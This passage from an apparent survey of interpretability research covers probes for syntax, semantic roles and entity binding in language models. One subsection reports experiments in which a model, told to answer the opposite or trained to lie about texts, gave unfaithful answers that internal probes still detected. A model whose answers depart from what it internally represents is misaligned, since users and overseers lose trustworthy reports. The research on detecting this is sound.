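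Allen-Zhu and Li trained 12-layer GPT-2-style models to predict the next digit, without giving them any trees. The models learned to continue strings in ways that obeyed the grammar most of the time, and they produced far too many different strings to have memorised them. A linear probe could recover the symbols above each digit in the tree almost perfectly. The attention patterns also fit dynamic programming. Tokens at the end of a phrase attended to the ends of nearby phrases, sometimes hundreds of digits away, which is where a parser would find the next piece to join.

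BERT-type models did not encode the deep levels in this way. BERT did reach a labeled F1 of 80.4% on English phrases, but English is a much easier test. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, sentences from the Penn Treebank's grammar average 28 tokens and contain little local ambiguity. For example, an adverb followed by an adjective must belong to an adjective phrase. A GPT-2-type model with only about 100,000 parameters can learn that grammar well. A good score on English trees therefore doesn't require the long-range computation that the artificial grammars require.

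Conversely, success on the artificial grammars shows what a transformer can learn, but a model trained on English may not learn the same things. Each of these models was trained on only one language, which had no meanings and no exceptions to its rules. Allen-Zhu and Li also chose grammars with neatly separated levels to get clear results, and they don't claim that the findings hold for all context-free grammars.

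*Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) argues that a model could find such trees from strings alone because sequences produced by the same symbol tend to occur in the same surroundings. A network can group sequences on that basis, treat each group as a unit and repeat the process one level up. The paper derives how much data this should take, and experiments with deep networks confirmed the prediction. This complicates the usual contrast between structure and surface statistics, because here the network learns the structure from the statistics of short sequences.

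Training can also remove structure that formed earlier. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained transformers on toy languages with hidden categories. In the simplest one, the model receives variants such as "dark red" and "small circle" and must produce one of eight labels, such as "red circle". Early in training, the last-layer hidden states for "red circle" and "red square" were closer together than those for labels with nothing in common. With enough training and a large enough model, the groups of hidden states for the eight labels became about equally far apart.

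Comparing the raw distances between hidden states would reveal the colour category early in training but not at the end. A linear classifier could separate red from blue at both stages, because a linear boundary can divide eight equally distant points into any two groups. It could therefore separate eight labels divided at random just as well, so its selectivity would be close to zero.

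## Who did what to whom

The subject of a passive sentence is the patient, so working out who did what to whom takes another step even with a perfect dependency tree. Probes for roles test whether a model's hidden states contain the result of that step.

### Guessing roles from the words

The best-known early method is edge probing. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) applied it to a wide range of properties, including semantic roles. An edge is a labelled link between two parts of a sentence, such as a verb and one of its phrases. The probe receives only the hidden states of these two parts and predicts the label. In "The author was saved by the lawyer", the label for "saved" and "the author" is "patient". In "The author saved the lawyer", it is "agent", although the two parts are the same words. A probe that gets both right must be using context that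 the language model has added to the hidden states. As a baseline, Tenney and colleagues trained probes on vectors for single words.

In ordinary text, the words alone are often enough to work out who did what to whom. Anyone who sees "chopped", "chef" and "onion", in any order, can guess that the chef did the chopping. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, cite experiments in which English and Russian speakers correctly guessed which of two nouns was the subject without seeing the word order. Probes can also identify roles from the words alone. In Voita and Titov's comparison on ELMo, a probe on static word vectors identified most semantic roles. An average like this is weak evidence of how well a probe handles sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author", where either person could plausibly have saved the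 other.

### Nouns in unexpected roles

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained probes on BERT and GPT-2 to tell whether a noun was the subject or the object of a transitive verb, using 864 nouns of each kind from annotated English text. Each layer got its own probe, a small network with 64 hidden units. They also trained a probe on the static word vectors and used it to separate the easy test nouns from the hard ones. A noun counted as typical if this word-only probe predicted its role correctly, as it might for "chef" as a subject, and as atypical if it did not.

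The probes did well on typical nouns at every layer. On atypical nouns, early-layer probes mostly predicted the noun's usual role, and accuracy became high only after the middle of the network. Typical nouns are so common that the average over all nouns was high at every layer, which hid the improvement on atypical nouns.

The words around an atypical noun can still help a probe identify its role. To remove this cue, Papadimitriou and colleagues swapped the subject and object of real sentences, turning "The chef chopped the onion" into "The onion chopped the chef". They swapped only nouns that were both singular or both plural, so verb agreement did not change and the two versions contained the same words. The probes were trained only on ordinary sentences, but in the upper layers they classified the nouns of both versions with high accuracy.

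This rules out word identity as the explanation, but not position, because the subject usually comes first in English. As a control, the team trained and tested new probes on sentences in which words had moved by at most two places. A noun near the beginning was still near the beginning. On atypical nouns these probes did about as well as chance, so a noun's rough position isn't enough to identify its role. (Chance is better than it sounds here. The word-only probe gets every atypical noun wrong by definition.)

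Neither test rules out the simpler possibility that the probe relies on word order. The subject of an active English clause comes before the verb and the object after it. A probe that relied on this order would succeed on the exchanged nouns but fail on the scrambled sentences, where moving words by two places can easily put "onion" on the other side of "chopped". Using word order to find subjects and objects is hardly a shortcut, since it is close to the actual rule of English. But it doesn't identify agents, because passive sentences reverse the order. Clauses with both a subject and a direct object are nearly always active, so they rarely show this reversal.

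Finding the agent is also harder in left-to-right models. GPT-2 computes the hidden state of "lawyer" without using the words that follow, so the state is identical in "The lawyer saved the author" and "The lawyer was saved by the author". If the model represents who saved whom, it has to do so at a later token.

### Sentences with reversed roles

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, tested agents and patients directly. They wrote 94 active sentences about two people, either of whom could be the agent, and made four variants of each. For "The lawyer saved the author" these were:

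| Variant | Roles | Syntax | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author was saved by the lawyer | same | different | same |
| The author saved the lawyer | reversed | same | same |
| The attorney rescued the writer | same | same | near-synonyms |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | reversed | different | near-synonyms |

The models were BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Persimmon with 8 billion, all trained only to predict words. Denning and colleagues represented each sentence by a single hidden state. For BERT they used the state of the special token at the start of each sentence, and for the others they used the state of the full stop. They rescaled every coordinate by its usual mean and spread so that a few large coordinates would not dominate, then measured the cosine between each variant's state and the original's.

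In all four models, the reversed sentence in the second row was closer to the original than the passive sentence in the first row, so roles did not matter most. This was true in nearly every set for BERT and in an estimated 77% to 91% of sets for Llama 2. The reversed sentence was also closer than the near-synonym version with the same roles and syntax, so shared words had a strong effect too. The main result held across layers.

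About 120 people rated the same pairs for similarity, without being told to pay attention to sentence structure. They rated the passive sentence as more similar to the original than the reversed sentence was. Their ratings for the passive and the near-synonym version did not differ reliably.

People do not always give roles this much weight, however. An earlier study, *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (Lee, Nair and Feldman, 2024), examined how models represent a verb after its participants have appeared in plausible or implausible roles. For instance, "arrested" fits better when a police officer is the agent and a thief is the patient than when the roles are reversed. The models were much more sensitive to which participants appeared than to their roles. Lee, Nair and Feldman point out that people's first predictions of a verb show a similar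 weakness, although the models were less consistent than people across different ways of changing the roles. The paper also warns that weak effects at the verb needn't mean that a model has processed the roles incorrectly.

Cosines have the same limitation, because a hidden state can encode roles perfectly and still give the results that Denning and colleagues found. Suppose that it consists of two numbers, a large one for the syntax and a small one for the roles:

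| Sentence | Hidden state | Cosine with the first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer saved the author | (3, 1) | 1 |
| The author saved the lawyer | (3, −1) | 0.8 |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | (−3, 1) | −0.8 |

The reversed sentence is much closer to the original than the passive is, but the second number shows who saved whom in all three. The experiment therefore shows that roles have little effect on the overall similarity of these vectors. Denning and colleagues needed a classifier to find out whether the vectors encode roles at all.

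### Twelve ways to give someone milk

A classifier for active and passive sentences could use a trick. Two sentences with the same people have the same roles if the order of the nouns differs and only one of the sentences contains "by". Denning and colleagues therefore wrote a second set of sentences with more varied syntax. Each one describes a person giving something to another, in one of 12 structures such as these:

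| Structure | Example |
|---|---|
| Active | The man gave the woman the milk |
| Active, with "to" | The man gave the milk to the woman |
| Active, emphasis on the recipient | It was the woman who the man gave the milk to |
| Passive | The woman was given the milk by the man |
| Passive, emphasis on the object | It was the milk that was given to the woman by the man |

Every structure also had a version in which the woman gives the man the milk. There were 50 sets of 24 sentences, or 1,200 sentences in all.

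The cosines again followed syntax more than roles. Pairs became less similar as they differed in more syntactic features, whether or not their roles matched. Among pairs that differed in one feature, those with the same roles were somewhat more similar in GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, but not in BERT. This advantage disappeared or reversed when pairs differed in two or three features. Among pairs that differed in none, those with the same roles were less similar in all four models. Part of that last result may come from the design, because two sentences from one set with exactly the same structure always have opposite roles.

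For the main test, Denning and colleagues subtracted one sentence's hidden state from another's and used a linear classifier to predict from the difference whether the roles were the same or reversed. They trained it on 10 of the 12 structures and tested it on the other two, and repeated this for all 66 possible choices of test structures. Each round had 9,000 training pairs and 200 test pairs. Half the pairs in each set had the same roles, so chance accuracy was 50%.

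Accuracy was often significantly above chance but mostly below 60%. The best layer, the fifth in GPT-2, averaged about 63%. Its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which structures were left out, and in nearly 35% of the rounds it did no better than chance. A score of 32% on 200 pairs is too low to be the result of guessing, so the classifier had probably learned a cue, such as the position of a noun, that indicated the opposite answer in the two new structures.

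For comparison, the paper uses a human score of 70.3%, the share of participants who rated a pair with the same roles as more similar than a pair with reversed roles, for structures that differed in one or two features. This score doesn't measure how well people understand the sentences, because nobody asked the participants who gave the milk to whom. Most would presumably have got that right.

### Could the classifier have succeeded?

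A low score on this test doesn't necessarily mean that the hidden states lack the roles, because subtraction can make a perfect encoding hard to use. Suppose that one number in the hidden state is +1 if the man gives the milk and −1 if the woman does. For an active and a passive sentence, there are four possible pairs:

| Active sentence | Passive sentence | Difference | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
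| man gives (+1) | man gives (+1) | 0 | same |
| woman gives (−1) | woman gives (−1) | 0 | same |
| man gives (+1) | woman gives (−1) | +2 | reversed |
| woman gives (−1) | man gives (+1) | −2 | reversed |

A linear classifier can set only one threshold on the difference. If it labels everything above 1 "reversed", it gets only the last row wrong, and if it labels everything below −1 "reversed", it gets only the third row wrong. The "same" cases lie between the two kinds of "reversed", so the best possible score is 75%.

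Adding more numbers to the hidden state doesn't raise this limit, for the same reason that a linear probe failed on the four statements about Paris and France. Let a₁ and b₁ be the hidden states of the active and passive sentences in which the man gives, and a₂ and b₂ those in which the woman gives. The classifier's score for a pair is s(a, b) = w · (a − b) + c, where w contains the weights and c is a constant. Then

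s(a₁, b₁) + s(a₂, b₂) = s(a₁, b₂) + s(a₂, b₁)

because each side contains the same four hidden states. The left side covers the pairs with the same roles and the right side those with reversed roles, so the classifier must get at least one of the four pairs wrong. Joining the two hidden states end to end instead of subtracting them leads to the same equation.

Denning and colleagues' test has this form. In each set, two unseen structures with two role assignments apiece make four pairs, two with the same roles and two with reversed roles. But the limit also depends on the order of subtraction, which the paper doesn't specify. If the sentence in which the man gives always came first in the reversed pairs, both of those pairs would have a difference of +2, and a single threshold could separate them from the same-role pairs.

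The 75% limit can't have applied in every round, because the GPT-2 classifier reached 99.5% in one of them. A random order of subtraction can't explain that score either, since about half of the reversed pairs would then have a difference of −2. The order must have helped the classifier, at least in that round. A 75% limit also wouldn't explain scores below 60%. The argument is therefore a reason for caution about this kind of test, but it doesn't explain the poor results by itself.

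Reading only one token may matter more. The main analysis of the 12 structures used only the special token or the full stop, although in the first experiment Denning and colleagues also tried the average over all tokens and BERT's hidden state for the verb, with much the same results. The hidden state at a full stop mostly has to help predict the start of the next sentence, and a model could keep the roles at the nouns or the verb, where later tokens can still use them through attention. Denning and colleagues agree that other tokens might contain the roles and that the encoding might not be linear.

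A more direct test would use one sentence at a time. A probe could predict from BERT's hidden state for "man" or "woman" whether that person gives or receives, with new people and new structures in the test set. This requires no subtraction, so the limit wouldn't apply.

### Roles in attention weights

Denning and colleagues did find a clear trace of roles in BERT's attention. For each attention head they collected ten weights per sentence, which measure how strongly the two people, the verb and the object attend to one another. (They left out the weights between the verb and the object, since neither is a person.) They joined the weights of two sentences and trained the same kind of classifier. The best of BERT's 144 heads, in layer 11, was right 79% of the time, and several others also did well. Its accuracy hardly depended on how different the two structures were:

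| Syntactic features that differ | GPT-2 hidden states, layer 5 | BERT's best attention head |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.8% | 80.1% |
| 1 | 65.8% | 79.4% |
| 2 | 62.4% | 79.2% |
| 3 | 54.2% | 78.4% |

In this head, the verb and the object both attended more to the agent than to the patient. The patient also attended more to the agent than the agent did to the patient. This held in most structures, wherever the two people appeared in the sentence. The analysis covered only BERT, because the other models process text from left to right.

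The abstract contrasts the attention heads with the hidden states, where the evidence for roles was weak. But a head computes its weights from the hidden states of the words. If the verb consistently attends to the agent, the hidden states of the verb and the two nouns must already distinguish the agent from the patient. So BERT's hidden states probably do encode roles, but in tokens the hidden-state classifier did not read or in a form it could not use. Whether this is also true of GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon is unknown, since nobody applied the attention test to them.

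### Role information in very small models

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) asked how much a model learns about roles from predicting text alone. They trained four models from scratch on Wikipedia articles. Not counting word vectors, the models have between 0.4 million and 57 million parameters, so the largest is smaller than GPT-2.

The task presents roles as questions. For "The dog took a long walk in the park", the answer to "Who took a walk?" is the agent, and the answer to "What did someone take?" is the patient. The model receives the question and then the sentence. The probe has two weight vectors, one for finding the first token of the answer and one for the last. The score is an F1 based on how many tokens the predicted and correct answers share.

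In the "frozen" condition, Griffiths and Musolesi kept the transformer layers fixed but trained the table of static word vectors along with the probe. They did this because the separator between question and sentence had never served that purpose during pre-training. In a stricter version, they trained only the probe and the vector of the separator. The scores are in per cent:

| Condition | 0.4M | 3.2M | 18.9M | 57M |
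|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable word vectors, untrained layers | 24.2 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 26.1 |
| Trainable word vectors, pre-trained layers | 36.4 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Everything trained on the task | 44.6 | 53.3 | 63.8 | 65.8 |
| Fixed word vectors, untrained layers | 24.4 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 28.0 |
| Fixed word vectors, pre-trained layers | 23.9 | 27.9 | 30.5 | 31.6 |

Pre-training adds 12 to 19 points when the word vectors are trainable. When they are fixed, the gain shrinks to 3.6 points in the largest model and 2.7 in the second largest, and the two smallest show no significant gain. Most of the 12 to 19 points therefore depend on training the word vectors for the task. Griffiths and Musolesi correctly argue that the word vectors can't be solving the task alone, since they are the same in "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog", but training can adjust them until the fixed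 layers produce something useful for the questions.

The stricter test may be too hard for the smallest models, which must learn the format of the task through a single vector. Griffiths and Musolesi also trained probes on each layer right after pre-training, using only 500 training examples and without changing any vectors. These probes scored 10% to 26%. When they tracked such probes during pre-training, those on the transformer layers scored about 10 points higher than those on the static vectors. Context clearly helps to answer the questions, although the earlier comparisons with untrained networks suggest that some of this benefit could come from merely mixing neighbouring words.

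These questions come from natural text, and many can be answered without knowing who did what to whom. "Who" calls for a person or an animal, and "where" for a place. In the example, a probe could find "in the park" without connecting it to the walk. The study includes no reversed sentences, so its results are compatible with those of Denning and colleagues.

#### Neurons for agents

Griffiths and Musolesi also looked for individual neurons that respond to particular roles. They disabled neurons whose activity distinguished one role from the others, then trained the model on the task and measured how its score for that role changed. Disabling the agent neurons lowered the score for agents by 2.9 and 1.9 points in the two smaller models, and raised it by 1.9 and 14.4 points in the two larger ones. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the scores were very low to begin with. In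 the smallest model, the score for agents fell from 2.9% to zero.

The repetitions on existing models are more convincing because they include five runs each and a control with random neurons. In these, the researchers disabled the neurons after training the probe. The score for agents fell by 9.4 points in the smaller GPT-2 model but by only 0.8 in the larger one. In the Pythia models, it fell by 8.3 points at 70 million parameters and did not change reliably at 410 million. Disabling random neurons made almost no difference. The smaller effect in larger models suggests that they spread the information over more neurons, which agrees with a further test in which Griffiths and Musolesi disabled whole layers. The experiments measure only the probe's score, so they don't show that the models use these neurons to predict text.

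### Circuits for instruments and places

Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, did measure the models' own predictions. They used pairs of unfinished sentences such as these:

- "The courier delivered the package to the", followed by "office"
- "The courier delivered the package with the", followed by "truck"

The office is the goal of the delivery and the truck is its instrument. For each role, they looked for a circuit, meaning a set of attention heads and feed-forward networks that together produce the right prediction. They gave every connection from one component u to a later component v a score:

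score(u → v) = (zᵤ − z′ᵤ) · gᵥ

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u for the two sentences, and gᵥ is an average gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction error reacts to small changes in the input of v. A connection gets a high score if it transmits a difference between the sentences and the prediction depends on that difference. The score estimates the effect of replacing one output with the other, so the researchers didn't have to run the model again for every connection. They kept the 200 connections with the largest scores.

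The models were three Pythia models with up to a billion parameters and a Llama model with about a billion. In the largest Pythia model, 20 components accounted for about 90% of the total score for each role, and Aljaafari and colleagues describe the circuits as highly localised. The 90% figure is less striking than it looks because the total counts only the 200 selected connections, which involve just 31 to 36 components. If all of these components were equally important, the top 20 would still account for about 60% of the total.

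Different roles used largely different components. The same role often used similar components in different models, with an overlap of 24% to 51%, but the connections between those components overlapped by only 11% to 17%. The circuits formed gradually over training.

These results don't bear directly on agents and patients, because neither is among the eight roles in the study. The roles include instrument, goal, location and time, which prepositions tend to mark. A model can use the preposition and the general topic of the sentence to predict a place after "to the", or a tool or vehicle after "with the". Aljaafari and colleagues rephrased the sentences for location and instrument to check whether the circuits depended on exact wording, and it made little difference. This suggests the circuits don't rely on a rule for one fixed phrase, but they could still rely on a set of rules for several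 prepositions. Such rules wouldn't help with "The lawyer saved the author", where no preposition marks the agent or the patient.

### Subtracting the syntax

If syntax dominates the similarity between sentences, removing it might make the roles visible. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, developed a way to do this and tested it on DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They averaged the vectors of sentences that have the same sequence of parts of speech but different meanings, such as "We can barely see the stars" and "You could neatly arrange the items". The meanings should roughly cancel out and leave a vector for the shared syntax. To remove it from a sentence vector X, they subtracted the part of X that points in the direction of the average S:

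X − (X · S / ‖S‖²) S

The toy example with lawyers and authors shows how this could help. The two active sentences have the same parts of speech, and their vectors, (3, 1) and (3, −1), average to S = (3, 0). For the first sentence, X · S and ‖S‖² are both 9, so subtracting S once leaves (0, 1). The reversed sentence becomes (0, −1). If the average for passives is (−3, 0), the passive with the original roles also becomes (0, 1). Sentences with the same roles now have the same vector, and the vector for the reversed sentence points the opposite way.

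Acevedo and colleagues built averages for meaning as well, from translations of each sentence into six languages. They then tested two probes on about 2,000 short sentences. The syntax probe had to identify the sequence of parts of speech. The meaning probe looked for a sentence's paraphrase and succeeded if the correct one was among the three nearest candidates. These are the best results across layers:

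| Removed from the sentence vector | Syntax probe | Meaning probe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| Average for its meaning | 85% | 66% |
| Average for its syntax | 10% | 90% |
| Average for another sentence's meaning | 85% | 83% |
| Average for another sentence's syntax | 81% | 85% |

Each average mainly affects its own probe, and the averages for unrelated sentences have little effect. This is good evidence that the two kinds of information are partly separable. It's less clear how much of what the study calls meaning concerns roles. The paraphrase of "We must carefully observe the rules" is "The rules must be followed with care", and most of the other candidates are about different topics, so a probe could find the right one from the topic, without any information about who follows what.

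The study also compared which sentences are neighbours in two sets of vectors. By this measure, removing the syntax made paraphrases less similar, although it helped the meaning probe. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that the subtraction may also remove information such as each noun's position relative to the verb, which is much of what distinguishes the agent from the patient in a language like English. They didn't include sentences with reversed roles, so we don't know whether the roles disappear with the syntax or remain, as in the toy example. Applying the subtraction to the sentences of Denning and colleagues would answer this.

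### Crossing role with position

*A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) uses a small design that controls for word order without removing anything. It keeps one person fixed, here the doctor, and combines both roles with both positions:

| | Doctor comes first | Doctor comes second |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor is the agent** | The doctor treated the lawyer | The lawyer was treated by the doctor |
| **Doctor is the patient** | The doctor was treated by the lawyer | The lawyer treated the doctor |

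The probe assigns probabilities to words, and the score is log(P(doctor) / P(lawyer)), which is positive if "doctor" is more probable. A probe that always favoured the first noun would give positive scores in the left column and negative scores in the right. A probe that only recognised passives would give the same score to both passive sentences, although the doctor is the agent in one and the patient in the other.

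The scores were 8.75 and 8.37 when the doctor was the agent, and −1.00 and −2.38 when the doctor was the patient. In all four sentences, the sign depends on the role, and position changes only the size of the score. Neither word order nor verb form alone could produce this pattern, so the model must have combined the two.

The positive scores are much further from zero than the negative ones. *A Bag of Concepts?* attributes this to the model being more confident about naming the agent than about rejecting the patient. Plausibility could also contribute, since doctors treat people more often than lawyers do. Either way, subtracting the average score for the patient sentences (−1.69) from the average for the agent sentences (8.56) cancels the bias, so the difference of 10.25 measures only how much the doctor's role matters. The four sentences are a single example with one verb, but the same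 comparison works for any two people and any verb that allows either of them to act.

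## Linking entities to their attributes within a text

The texts "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." and "Greg is a physicist. Laura is a nurse." mention the same two people and the same two jobs. If probes detected these four items in a model's hidden states, their output would be the same for both texts and wouldn't show who has which job. This is called the binding problem, and it arises whenever a text gives several entities attributes of the same kind, much as the problem of agents and patients arises when either of two people could have acted. A model can learn from its training data that Paris is in France, but only the text links Greg to nursing, so the hidden states the model computes for that text must contain the link.

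### Reading an entity's current state

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, probed BART and T5 for links between entities and their attributes. In both of these older models, an encoder reads the text in both directions and a decoder writes the continuation. The study used Alchemy texts, which list the contents of several beakers and then give instructions to drain, pour or mix them, and TextWorld texts, which are transcripts of a simple adventure game with rooms, chests and keys.

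The probe decides whether a fact such as "the first beaker has 2 green" is true at the end of the text. It receives the average hidden state of the fact, written as a sentence and run through the encoder, and the average hidden state of the words that mention the entity. In Alchemy, these words are the beaker's description at the start of the text, which gives its initial contents. If the contents later change, the probe can succeed only if the encoder has added information about the later events to those hidden states.

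The table shows the percentage of entities for which the probe got every fact right:

| Method | Alchemy | TextWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 96.9 |
| Probe on T5 without training on such texts | 74.1 | 94.3 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9 | 74.5 |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7 | 74.1 |
| Always giving the most frequent final state | 32.4 | 81.8 |

The probe beat every baseline, but by less than its raw scores suggest. With T5, it got every fact about every entity right in only 14.3% of Alchemy texts and 53.8% of TextWorld texts.

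As a further control, Li and colleagues tested whether the information is attached to the right entity. In Alchemy, they tried to read the state of one beaker from the description of another, and accuracy fell almost to the 32.4% baseline. But in TextWorld, reading the state of a chest from the mentions of some other object lowered T5's score only from 94.6% to 93.2%. The probe could still pick out the right fact because its other input, the vector for the fact, identifies the chest. The TextWorld result is therefore weak evidence that the model attaches facts to particular entities, and the Alchemy result is much better evidence.

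Later work was less encouraging. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) tested models' predictions instead of their hidden states, and the results suggested that the models either did not capture the state of the world or did not use it. Left-to-right models also can't update the hidden states of an early description. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) probed the last token's hidden state in Llama 3.1 70B for the overall contents of seven boxes and didn't find them. The paper also warns that accuracy can overstate how well some of its probes work. If each box holds three objects, a probe that labels every object as absent from a given box is correct for 18 of the 21 objects.

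### Binding vectors

Instead of probing for each fact, Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, looked for a general mechanism that links any entity to any attribute. They proposed that a model adds a label to each item, and that linked items get matching labels:

h(Greg) = f(Greg) + b₁  h(nurse) = f(nurse) + c₁

h(Laura) = f(Laura) + b₂  h(physicist) = f(physicist) + c₂

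Here f is the part of the hidden state that encodes the item itself, and the b's and c's are the labels, or binding vectors. To find Laura's job, the model selects the attribute whose label matches hers. The labels don't depend on the items, so the first person in any text of this form would get b₁.

This makes the difference between two labels easy to estimate. Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the hidden states of first entities from those of second entities and averaged over 500 samples. The items vary and cancel out, which leaves b₂ − b₁. Adding this difference to the first person's hidden state and subtracting it from the second person's should exchange the two labels. They tested this on a Llama model with 30 billion parameters, using short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one. These are the percentages of answers that still agreed with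 the original text:

| Labels exchanged | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Countries | 0 | 3 |
| People | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 97 | 99 |

Swapping one set of labels reverses the answers, and swapping both sets restores them. Random vectors of the same length have almost no effect. This is unusually direct evidence because the intervention changes the links between people and countries without changing any of the people or countries.

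The labels also transferred between tasks. With three entities, labels estimated from sentences about fruit gave 80% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for the task's own labels and 33% for guessing. Labels from longer biographical texts gave only 47%. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a mechanism other than binding vectors.

### From binding vectors to propositions

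In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used this mechanism to build a probe that outputs whole statements, such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse). They worked with Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and texts about two people who each have a country, a job and a favourite food.

The first step uses a separate linear probe to find each type of item, such as names, countries or occupations. Each probe has a vector for every possible value, such as "nurse", computed as the average hidden state for that value minus the average over all values. For each token, the probe outputs the value whose vector has the largest dot product with the token's hidden state, or "none" if no dot product exceeds a threshold.

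The second step measures which items belong together. Feng and colleagues first erased the links by moving both people's labels to their midpoint, and did the same for the attributes, so that the model could only guess. They then calculated which pairs of small changes, one to a person and one to an attribute, would make the correct answer more likely again. Out of 5,120 dimensions, 50 were enough to capture the links. The similarity of two tokens is

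d(s, t) = (SUᵀhₛ) · (SUᵀhₜ)

where Uᵀ keeps those 50 dimensions and S weights each one by its importance. The third step assigns each attribute to the most similar name. Suppose that only two dimensions matter, and that the weighted vectors are (2, 1) for "Greg", (−1, 2) for "Laura", (2, 0) for "nurse" and (−1, 1) for "physicist":

| | Greg | Laura | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 4 | −2 | WorksAs(Greg, nurse) |
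| physicist | −1 | 3 | WorksAs(Laura, physicist) |

Each test text contained six facts. Feng and colleagues built the probe from template sentences only, then also tested it on short stories and on Spanish translations of those stories. They compared it with asking the model about each fact. One of their measures is the number of correct statements divided by the number of different statements in the output and the answer key combined. If five of six statements are correct, the score is 5/7, or 0.71. By this measure, the probe did about as well as direct questions on all three sets of texts. When all six statements had to be correct, it did clearly worse than direct questions on the Spanish texts, partly because the probe for foods transferred less well.

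#### When the answers depart from the text

Feng and colleagues also tested situations in which the model gives answers that contradict the text. They put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the text in one test, and trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts in another. The model's answers became less accurate in both cases, but the probe's output stayed close to the text.

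A third test, on gender stereotypes, used texts that made clear, for example, that a CEO was a woman and a nurse was a man. Both the model's answers and the probe were less accurate when the genders went against the stereotype, but the probe was much less biased. This suggests that part of the bias arises when the model links entities to their attributes, and part when it produces an answer.

A program that only parsed the text would also be unaffected by an instruction to answer the opposite. The probe's accuracy therefore shows that the correct links are still available in the hidden states, but not that the model treats them as true. Feng and colleagues recommend using such probes to detect unfaithful answers, but not to certify that answers are faithful.

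The method also has two technical limits. With three people, the similarity measure didn't clearly separate the second from the third. The probe also doesn't detect the relation itself. It outputs "WorksAs" because "nurse" is a job, so it couldn't distinguish the city where someone was born from the city where they live.

### Labels that count

More recent work suggests that the labels largely encode order. A 2024 study, described in *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), found a small set of dimensions that encode whether an entity came first, second or third. Changing the hidden state along these dimensions linked the entity to a different attribute.

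Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, extended the idea to several relations per entity. In one of their texts, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. All four attributes are cities, so their type can't give the relation away. Dai and colleagues gave each city a pair of numbers:

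| | First relation (origin) | Second relation (residence) |
|---|---|---|
| First person (Sean) | Phoenix (1, 1) | Perm (1, 2) |
| Second person (Jose) | Austin (2, 1) | Berlin (2, 2) |

A linear probe on layer 15 of Llama 3 8B predicted both numbers almost perfectly from two to five dimensions. When the researchers gradually moved the hidden state of "Berlin" out of its cell in this grid, the model became less likely to answer "Berlin". Disturbing random dimensions had little or no effect.

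The relation number could just count the cities mentioned for each person. To test this, Dai and colleagues changed the order of the attributes for later entities but kept the original numbers. A probe trained on the altered texts still explained about 80% of the variation in the original ones, so word order alone doesn't fully explain the relation number. Relations with similar meanings also had similar representations. On the test with gender stereotypes, the method was 95% accurate when the genders fitted the stereotype and 94% when they didn't, better than the earlier similarity measure in both cases. However, the texts were synthetic, and a probe trained on one subject area often needed a correction for the average difference between areas before it worked on another.

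Yufa Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, found that the models apparently count facts rather than names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear.", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. Zhou examined the last hidden state of a question about Carol, just before the model answers. This state was closer to the typical state for a second fact than to the typical state for a third in 99.2% of cases in Qwen2.5 7B, and in 96.2% in both Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B.

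Zhou then averaged the change in this hidden state when a question switches from one fact to another, such as from the first to the second. Adding this average to the hidden state for a question about a new list of four facts often made the model answer with the fact in the corresponding position. This worked in 84.1% of cases for Qwen, 53.9% for Gemma and 36.2% for Llama, while random changes of the same size almost never worked. Using the full change from the same list worked in more than 90% of cases in all three models, so the lower figures for the average change suggest that order is only part of the explanation in some models.

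This seems to contradict an earlier result by Feng and Steinhardt, who swapped the position information of two entities and found that the links to their attributes hardly changed. But they made the swap after the model had computed the entities' hidden states. If the model turns order into a label as it reads, swapping the position information later does not change the label.

### Other ways to find the answer

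Counting becomes unreliable in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found that they combine three ways of finding an entity. To separate them, the researchers used pairs of texts that list what several people love and end with a question about one of them:

| | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Fourth pair | Question about |
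|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text | Ann: ale | Joe: jam | Pete: pie | Tim: tea | Tim |
| Second text | Joe: ale | Ann: pie | Pete: jam | Tim: tea | Ann |

They replaced the last hidden state of the first text with that of the second, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. The new answer reveals what the hidden state contained:

| Information in the replaced state | Answer from the first text |
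|---|---|
| The position of the pair (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |

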